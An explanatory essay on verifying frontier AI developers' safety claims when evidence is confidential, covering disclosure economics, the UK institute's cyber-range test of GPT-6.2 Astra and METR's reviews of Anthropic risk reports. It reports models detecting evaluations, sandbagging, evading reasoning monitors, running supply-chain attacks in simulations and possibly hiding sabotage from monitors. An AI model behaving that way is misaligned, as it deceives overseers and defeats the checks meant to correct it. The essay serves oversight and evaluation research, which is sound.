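# Verifying AI developers' safety claims when the evidence is confidential

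## What do AI developers claim about safety progress, and why is the evidence secret?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models regularly make public statements about how safe their models are and how well their safety work is going. A safety-progress claim is a developer's statement that it has met a safety milestone, that a safeguard works, that it followed a practice it had promised, or that a model has not crossed a threshold of danger. Legislators, customers and investors act on these claims, but few of them can check the claims because the evidence is in test logs, training records and internal discussions that the developer keeps confidential.

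The developer makes a safety claim and holds the evidence for it. The reader is anyone outside the company who has to decide whether to believe the claim. There may also be a checker, meaning any person or body that examines the evidence on behalf of readers who cannot see it, such as a government institute, a non-profit research group or an auditing firm. A checker needs privileged access, meaning access to models, data, documents or staff that the public does not have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that a checker can do with this access. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation means measuring what a model or company is like, whatever the company has said about it. A checker may verify every claim a company makes and still think the company unsafe.

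In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that outsiders could check, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had hacked third parties during testing. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, discusses these events together and calls the gap between fast-growing capabilities and the slow-growing capacity to check them "verification asymmetry". Readers can check a mathematical proof without relying on a separate checker because it contains all the evidence for its conclusion, whereas a sentence in a company's safety document contains almost none.

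### Four kinds of claim

Developers sometimes claim that a capability has stayed below a threshold. They name certain levels of capability in advance, such as early-warning thresholds, and promise more caution once a model reaches them. They report where their models stand in a risk report, a developer's written case about how dangerous its models are and why it considers the risk acceptable. In August 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a risk report that covered, among other topics, AI speeding up AI research. The company wrote that its research had sped up significantly because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

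Claims about safeguards are more familiar. For example, a developer might say that a filter on its chatbot blocks nearly all requests for help with making a pathogen. A checker has to establish that the filter runs on the product people use and that it blocks what the developer says it blocks.

Some safety claims are about what a company did. After a series of incidents in 2026 in which models acted against their developers' intentions, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had slowed down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety. No test of the finished model could confirm that. A checker would need to see schedules and computing records and talk to staff. This is part of the reason for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on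 embedded evaluation* (2026) lists verifying that the company is keeping its safety commitments as one of their tasks.

The last kind is the research milestone, a result that the developer names in advance. Meeting or missing it is meant to show whether a safety plan is working. The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. In January, a developer announces that by September it will have a monitor that can catch at least 95 percent of its main coding model's attempts at sabotage. The monitor is a second AI model that reads the coding model's work. In September, the developer announces that it has met the milestone.

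That example is much more specific than most real claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that what companies currently say about losing control of AI is too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company makes a set of public claims covering all the important questions. Cotra, who has worked on investigations of AI companies with the evaluation non-profit METR, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" claims, and that the field first needs far more concrete evidence from companies and from outside investigators who look for it the way scientists do. This is a good objection, but verification is still possible when a developer commits to a number and a date. A checker can confirm only what a claim specifies, so if a company says merely that its models are safe, even a checker with complete access would have to decide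 what the company meant.

### Why developers keep the evidence secret

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

One reason for secrecy is commercial. Evidence about how fast a company's research is moving, or how a model came to behave as it does, often includes the methods that made the model good. When an outside checker writes about such evidence, the developer may ask for redaction, the removal of confidential passages before publication. Anthropic asked for extensive redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and described them as aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers".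 That description fits both a commercial worry, that the company will lose money if its rivals catch up, and a public-spirited one, that helping rivals will speed up a race to build dangerous systems. A reader cannot tell which worry led to a given cut.

One reason for secrecy is that a full account of how a safeguard failed could show attackers how to get past it. Brundage and colleagues say that developers already withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for this reason. They expect developers to withhold more of this information as criminals and states make more use of AI.

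Developers also keep some evidence secret because it contains personal data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces the company's description of the training data for its Claude 4 models, which includes non-public data from third parties and data from users who had opted in to its use for training. A company cannot publish those records. Logs of real conversations, which are some of the best evidence of how a safeguard performs in use, raise the same problem.

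Sharing confidential evidence also creates a security risk, because everyone who holds a secret is another target for theft. In a security update, METR (2026) described two incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Such incidents are a reason to choose checkers carefully and keep their number small, but not to do without them.

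All of these reasons are sometimes genuine, but some work better than others as pretexts. Personal data is a rather poor pretext, since a developer can usually publish counts and summaries without names. The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold the details of a failure but a much weaker reason to withhold the result, since knowing that a filter failed in 12 out of 100 trials helps an attacker very little. Trade secrecy is the best pretext, because outsiders cannot judge what a rival would learn from a passage they have not read.

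A company can also honestly call a safety result commercially sensitive when it is sensitive only because it is bad. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), a standard work on why managers withhold information, counts information as proprietary if disclosing it could change the firm's future earnings. A failed safety test fits that definition because disclosing it might drive away customers or attract regulators' attention.

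Secrecy between companies also harms safety. Cotra observes that competitors find it legally and socially hard to share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published documents, which seldom give enough detail to copy the methods. The argument that disclosure would accelerate rivals is therefore weakest when the hidden passage describes a way of making models safer.

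### Why readers cannot treat silence as a confession

Instead of relying on a checker, a reader could assume the worst about anything a developer withholds. Economists have studied this strategy closely, and it works very well under the right conditions. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the basic result in 1981. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses the example of a salesman whose buyers expect any product information he withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

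Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have run a perfect safety test on their models and scored 90, 50 and 40. Each holds a result that nobody can fake and wants readers to rate it as highly as possible. Readers know the three scores but not which developer has which. If all three developers keep quiet, readers' best estimate for each is the average, 60.

That suits B and C, but A loses 30 points by staying silent, so it publishes. Readers now know that the two silent developers have scores of 50 and 40, so they rate each at 45. That is less than B's 50, so B publishes too. Only C remains, and readers correctly rate it at 40 although it has published nothing. Readers end up knowing all three scores even though nobody forced the developers to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

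This conclusion holds only if publishing has no downside for developers and readers know that each developer has a result. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states a third condition, that the developer must be able to prove any true claim. AI developers do not meet all these conditions. The next two changes to the example show how much the conclusion depends on them.

Robert Verrecchia introduced a cost of disclosure in 1983. Suppose that publishing gives away trade secrets worth 20 points. A still publishes, because its 90 points less 20 leaves 70, and silence would bring 60 at best. B has 50 points and would be left with 30. It stays silent, because silence would bring 40 even if readers mistook it for C, the worst of the three. Readers rate both silent developers at 45, which is 5 points too low for B and 5 too high for C. In general, firms disclose results above a certain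 quality and withhold those below it. As Christina Zhu points out in slides on Verrecchia's model, this threshold falls if the cost of disclosure shrinks with time, which may explain why some news comes out late. Training secrets lose their value quickly, so an AI developer may be able to publish next year what it withholds now, but readers will have to decide about the model before then.

Dye's 1985 paper removed a different assumption, that readers know whether a developer has evidence. Publishing is free again. Suppose there are six developers, two of each quality, and only one of each pair has run the test. The three that have not run it do not know their scores and have nothing to publish. The A that ran the test publishes its 90. If the tested B and the tested C say nothing, five developers are silent, with true scores of 90, 50, 50, 40 and 40, and readers rate each of them at the average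 of 54. The tested B does better by withholding its 50, and the tested C gains 14 points by withholding its 40. Unravelling therefore stops after one step, even though publishing is free.

Both obstacles are present in AI. A developer that publishes nothing about its model's ability to deceive its overseers, for example, may never have tested for it, may be unable to show the result without exposing how it trains its models, or may have disliked what it found. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so a developer hiding a bad result can cite confidentiality as an innocent explanation. A visible redaction helps somewhat because it tells readers that evidence exists, but they still don't know whether the developer is protecting its training methods or hiding a bad result.

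*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) rejects as "common, but incorrect" the idea that disclosure costs must lead to strategic silence. Where very bad outcomes are frequent enough, firms will disclose despite the cost to avoid being mistaken for the worst. If the cost in the three-developer example stays at 20 but C has a dangerous model that scores minus 200, readers will rate a silent B at minus 75, the average of B and C, so B will accept the cost and publish. Since the harms at issue in AI safety may be very large, readers who took silence seriously enough might get more disclosure than the older models predict. But the same paper assumes that only the firm observes its disclosure cost, and estimates from data that this cost is high on average and varies considerably. A reader who doesn't know a silent developer's cost cannot tell whether it has too much to lose by publishing or would merely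 rather not.

Punishing silence can also backfire. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), a sender must spend resources to gather evidence, and the prospect of unravelling leads it to gather less. Similarly, a company that expects readers to demand every result may run fewer tests. The model assumes that senders cannot falsify or hide evidence, which is optimistic for an AI company, but its warning about incentives seems sound. Readers need to know what a developer found, and they also need some assurance that it looked for bad news.

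A checker can help with both of the classic obstacles. Showing evidence to a few people who must keep it confidential harms the developer much less than publishing it, and those people can tell readers whether the evidence exists. Readers then depend on the checker's word and must ask what would make it trustworthy.

### Five conditions for relying on a confirmation

In the invented milestone, the developer promised a monitor that catches 95 percent of sabotage attempts. In September it announces that the monitor caught 480 of 500 attempts, or 96 percent, and that an outside checker has confirmed the result. A reader can rely on the confirmation if five conditions hold: the checker examined the right system, the evidence was complete, the evidence was authentic, the checker drew a sound inference from it, and the public received a faithful report of the conclusion. If any condition fails,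 the claim may still be true, but the confirmation is no longer a reason to believe it. A reader who is 90 percent sure of each condition, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 59 percent sure that all five hold.

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, as training goes on. Suppose the checker tested the monitor against a checkpoint from July, but the coding model in use since September has had two more months of training and now writes sabotage that the monitor catches only 70 percent of the time. The checker's findings are correct, but for a model that nobody uses any more. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They also point out that a developer may use its riskiest systems only internally, where a test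 of the public product would miss them. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a setting where certifying evidence is costly and the facts keep changing. In that model, senders with fresh observations certify them and senders with stale ones stay silent. A confirmation without a date or a named checkpoint therefore deserves some suspicion, because the test behind it may be out of date.

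**Complete evidence.** This time the checker has the current model, but the developer ran the test four times, each with a different set of sabotage attempts. The monitor caught 81, 84, 88 and 96 percent, and the developer handed over only the last run. The checker correctly finds nothing wrong with that run. Brundage and colleagues note that publicly available information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld its negative findings. Privileged access changes this only if the checker can search for evidence itself. If the developer chooses what to hand over, it can withhold negative findings from the checker just as it could from the public.

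**Authentic evidence.** Suppose instead that there was only one run and the checker received all the results in a table with 500 rows, but someone at the company had first relabelled 70 missed attempts as caught. The true figure is 410 out of 500, or 82 percent, so the milestone was not met. Recalculating the percentage from the table will still give 96. The checker might notice the change by repeating the test on the company's machines or comparing the table with logs that the staff could not edit. Authenticity is the hardest condition to secure against a determined developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and an auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest, which is not yet feasible.

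Even honest and complete records may not support the developer's claim. Employees wrote the 500 sabotage attempts, and most were crude, such as deleting a file or sending a password to an outside address. The monitor catches crude sabotage very well but subtle sabotage hardly at all. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions from scientific journal clubs: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? In her biology example, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. But the cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a high score on these attempts supports a claim only about the kind of sabotage that employees write.

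Unlike proteins, many AI models show evaluation awareness, an ability to tell that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. If the 500 attempts had come from the coding model itself, it might have held back its more skilful efforts whenever a task looked like a test. Training can also distort results. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment benchmarks, the standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A checker can meet the first three conditions with diligence and good access, but this one also requires scientific judgement in a field with no settled methods, and competent checkers may disagree.

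**Faithful report.** Finally, suppose the checker does everything right and reports that the monitor caught 96 percent of the attempts written by employees, but that this result gives no basis for predicting how it would do against subtler ones. The developer could quote only the first half of that sentence in its announcement, or redact the second half on the ground that it would help attackers. Readers would then believe something the checker does not, even though no one had lied.

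Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had a public version and a private one. In the public version, the company stated that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was compatible with that estimate but left out the doubt. METR read both versions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

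## What can a government AI institute confirm with privileged access?

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests AI models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Between May and October 2026, its name changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

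Both bodies can run their own tests on models that the public cannot use, so they do not have to rely on a developer's test results. This puts them in a good position to confirm what a model can do, but it is harder for them to confirm that a model will behave well.

### How the institutes get access

The American center depends on voluntary agreements with companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had also renegotiated the first two to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

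These agreements let the center evaluate models before and after release and do other research. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because evaluators can learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to help with hacking. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

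The announcement gives no scores from those evaluations, no duration for the agreements and no rule about who decides what the public may read. It mentions "information-sharing" without specifying whether that covers internal documents or training records. This vagueness is normal in the field. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant outsiders access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. When the center publishes nothing about a model, the reason is therefore as hard to infer as when a developer publishes nothing.

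The White House has since added a second set of undisclosed terms. On 3 August 2026 it announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If a developer announced that its model had passed testing under this framework, readers would not know what the model had to do to pass.

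The UK institute has published much more about its recent work, including a test that shows what access it had in practice. From 10 to 13 November 2026, it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November and the institute published its results on 1 December, so for two weeks customers had OpenAI's account of the model's hacking ability but not the institute's.

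### A test of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

The claim under test came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI defines "Critical", the top tier for cybersecurity, by two capabilities, either of which is enough for a model to qualify. The first is finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws that a system's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a target with strong security, given only a high-level goal.

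While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold. It later announced that Astra had reached it, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reported, and in November it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. Most claims about thresholds are reassurances that a model has stayed below one. OpenAI was instead admitting that its model had crossed one, but the claim still needed checking because a high risk rating also advertises how powerful a model is.

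The institute checked it with a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. The range, named Zero Energy, represents the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in this one. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models could discover and exploit a way in that nobody had planted.

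GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July and rated one tier lower, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

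Twelve successes out of 12 is strong evidence about this network. If the runs were independent, a model with a 75 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 about 3 percent of the time. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating for both models. The results bear on the second of OpenAI's two criteria, the new attack on a hardened target. They don't show that either model meets the first, which is the ability to break into many real-world critical systems, but OpenAI's definition requires only one.

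Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details several caveats that affect how well the result fits even that criterion. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, so the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute also misconfigured a setting, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively began where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

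That mistake is the confirmation's most serious weakness, because OpenAI's criterion requires an end-to-end attack and the models may have skipped part of the beginning. In the next version of the range, the institute plans to test the two stages separately, starting one test outside the network and the other from a foothold inside it. Until then, the institute's result supports the rating well but not conclusively.

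The disabled safeguards would matter a great deal to a claim about the public product, but they matter less to this claim because the rating concerns what the model can do. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help. The network test does not show whether those safeguards work.

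The same test would have given much weaker support to a claim that the model could not break in. A success proves that a model is able to break in, but a failure may only mean that it needed another try. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success would fail 12 times in a row about 28 percent of the time. According to Thesis9, the institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts, and it wants readers to treat its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A government test can therefore confirm much more firmly that a model has crossed a threshold than that it has not, and developers mostly want outsiders to believe the second kind of claim.

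### When a model recognises the test

A model in Zero Energy had no internet connection and no real users, and it was attacking a fictional company. A capable model may notice such details and conclude that it is in a test, and this evaluation awareness can distort the results. The model may behave better than it would in real use, or it may do worse than it can on a test of skill, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester who sees a low score for a dangerous skill must then work out whether the model lacks the skill or hid it.

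This is a practical problem with current models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, the document on testing and risks that OpenAI published with the two models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The second finding makes the first more serious, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it has detected a test.

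Suppose a coding model sabotages a share *m* of its tasks when it believes they are real, and none when it thinks they are tests. If it recognises a share *r* of tests, evaluators will observe sabotage in a share (1 − *r*) × *m* of them. With *m* at 10 percent and *r* at 80 percent, they will see it in 2 percent of tests. A model that sabotages 2 percent of its tasks and never recognises a test would produce the same result. Evaluators can tell the two models apart only if they have a good estimate of *r*. Running more tests of the same kind will not provide one, because it will only measure the 2 percent figure more precisely.

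Evaluation awareness does little to weaken the network result, because a model cannot break into a network just by knowing that it is simulated. That knowledge might have made the models more willing to try, but OpenAI's rating is about ability.

Tests of how a model chooses to act are especially unreliable if the model can recognise them. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, September 2026) describes a UK institute test in which the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. If the model recognised some of the simulations, it might have held back, in which case 29.2 percent underestimates how often it would do this in the real world. Or it might have treated them as a game in which nobody could get hurt, in which case the figure is too high. The result is still alarming because it shows that the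 model will do this under some conditions, but it does not predict how often this would happen outside a test.

Evaluators should make their tests more realistic, but each new generation of models may get better at detecting the remaining differences from real use. Evaluators could also compare test behaviour with logs of real use, examine the model's internal workings for signs that it is treating the input as a possible test, or test checkpoints from before the model learned to recognise tests. An institute that receives only the final model can do little of this, which is one argument for placing evaluators inside companies.

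### What a government adds, and what it may want

Governments know things about attackers that private evaluators do not. The National Cyber Security Centre could help the UK institute decide what counts as a well-defended network, and the American center can bring in specialists from other agencies and test models in classified settings. These advantages matter most for weapons, because an evaluator with a security clearance can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one, and discuss the reasons with colleagues, without publishing the answer or the explanation.

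A government institute also doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. The September result is some evidence that the UK institute is independent in practice, since it published a finding that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed. Public money can be scarce, however. The American center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. With that $10 million, it has to keep up with at least five of the world's richest technology companies.

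An institute that takes no fees from developers still depends on them for access. As long as that access is voluntary, a company that dislikes one report can offer less for the next, so an institute that wants to test next year's models has a reason to be tactful about this year's. Members of Congress have proposed laws that would make some access compulsory. NIST describes the American center as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and related research on commercial AI, so the center may have to contradict companies while also being responsible for keeping up good relations with them.

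A change of political priorities can quickly weaken a government AI institute. The American center hired a director in April 2026 and lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the center still had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, a company the center tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

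The center has also moved closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry, while others think that being nearer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both may be right. Better funding would let the center run better tests, but readers outside government would not benefit if they never saw the results.

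Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to fix because some of it is necessary. A classified test is valuable because it uses knowledge that the government cannot publish. But if officials say only that they found a model acceptable, readers have to trust the state instead of the company, and the state has its own interests. It may want its national companies to beat foreign competitors, or want to use the model's hacking abilities itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The same principle applies to a government's unpublished verdict on a model.

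### The five conditions

A government institute usually knows which version of a model it tested, but the developer chooses that version, and it may change during the test. This happened when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation outside government, tested the same model. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, had rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. SecureBio's work had made the model safer, but its first result no longer applied to the latest variant. An institute should ideally repeat its main tests on the model that the public receives, to meet the condition of the right system.

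An institute that runs its own tests can be much surer that the evidence is complete. OpenAI could not have run the network test four times and shared only the best attempt, because the institute ran every attempt itself and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's failures along with its successes. This advantage is limited to what the institute can test, so it does not extend to claims about a company's practices or the results of its internal tests.

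An institute that produces its own results can also be largely confident that they are authentic, because nobody at the developer could relabel them. But when the institute reaches a model through the company's servers, it has to trust the company to connect it to the model it asked for. A company caught swapping models would lose a great deal, and a swap is much harder to hide from evaluators who will later use the public version. This risk is smaller than those that come with accepting a developer's data.

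What a government institute can soundly infer depends on the claim. It could test the invented sabotage monitor much better than the developer's employees did, since their sabotage attempts were mostly crude. It could ask cyber specialists to write subtler attempts, run them past the September version of the monitor and count how many it caught. This would be a good test of whether the monitor catches sabotage written by skilled humans, but a poorer test of whether it catches sabotage by the coding model itself.

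The two countries differ most in how they report their evaluations. The UK institute published its design, its results and its own setup error, so readers could judge how far the evidence supported OpenAI's rating. The most widely repeated figure was still five hours, the time of the quickest run, but readers could see that this was only about a third of the median because the median was public. The American center's evaluations may be just as careful, but as long as it publishes none of them, they give customers and state legislators no reason to believe a developer's claim.

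## What does an outside review of a company's unpublished evidence add?

Anthropic bases its claim that its models are very unlikely to sabotage its research partly on how it trained them, how it monitors them and what its staff have noticed. A government institute that can only run the models sees little of this evidence.

An outside reviewer can see more than the public because the developer gives it an unredacted copy of its risk report. The reviewer can ask questions, and sometimes sees supporting documents or interviews staff. It then publishes an opinion on whether the report's argument is sound and whether the developer had good reasons for its redactions. The job is similar to refereeing a scientific paper. A referee can find a gap in the reasoning or ask for missing data, but seldom repeats the experiment.

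### A review that relied on good faith

Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, was very low but not negligible. The report considered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. Its main arguments were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

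METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts the report's conclusion but not all of its reasoning. METR thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not compromised its tests of the model's behaviour. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic changed its report in response.

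METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that its assessment depended on but that it could not test itself. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous capability. Another was that METR knew everything about the model that a researcher would consider essential. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers, which makes a false answer riskier because any of them might object. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's beliefs were broadly consistent with the checklist, which is reassuring but not very strong evidence about a whole company.

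The checklist exposed one mistake. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a model loses reward for writing down suspicious thoughts, it may learn to leave them out, which makes their absence weaker evidence of good intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

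This is a success for outside review, but it depended on Anthropic's willingness to look again and admit the error. A dishonest company could have repeated its first answer. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. When it published the review, METR said it had to assume good faith on many points and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

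### How a reviewer judges redactions

Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions as well as its argument, and set four criteria for the redactions. Scope is how much the company removed and what kind of material it was. Justification is whether the company's public reason for a redaction fits the passage. The balancing test is whether the company struck a reasonable balance between its legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing. Materiality is whether any removed passage bears on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the company.

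METR used the same criteria in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerned a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages and labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that the company could safely release some information from one of them. Readers of the public version could not have made these small corrections.

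Materiality is probably the most useful criterion for outsiders, because it indicates whether the hidden text might have changed their minds. It does not settle whether the company should publish that text. In the 2025 review, METR identified two redactions as material to its assessment: an estimate of the increase in computing and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR still thought Anthropic was right to withhold both, so readers had to rely on its judgment about material evidence they could not see.

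The criteria also apply only to text in the developer's report. In the March review, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and did not assess whether Anthropic should have made each answer public. It withdrew some objections after private explanations and marked them as "resolved by private correspondence". In one case, METR had asked what made Opus 4.6 more willing to help with AI safety research. Anthropic told it, but readers learn only that the answer was satisfactory. A developer could exploit this by leaving an awkward fact out of its report and supplying it only if the reviewer asks.

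Private answers can also make a reviewer more worried. Anthropic told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than the report stated. METR became slightly less worried that the model could carry out sabotage unnoticed, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of the main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It also said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

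Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original to readers. This was a good decision because the revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones, so anyone who read only the second review would have thought Anthropic's first attempt was better than it was.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. A veto can make published reviews look too favourable, because readers never see the ones that a company blocks. But METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people could have asked where the review was if Anthropic had blocked it.

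### A missing answer in a survey

In May 2026, METR published a much more critical review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of its researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

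The survey's key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 1 percent and one who put it at 45 percent would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticised the survey's wording. A label above the question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged employees to understate what the model could do.

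Five of the 16 employees had at first given more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". As METR put it, the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 employees put the chance below 50 percent, some of them after a follow-up, and that one had not directly answered.

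One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the risk, but this error shows that even an expert reviewer can repeat a developer's mistake if it sees only a summary. In its March review, METR discussed the same survey and wrote that all five employees had changed their answers. It corrected this only after Anthropic shared more about the follow-up conversations.

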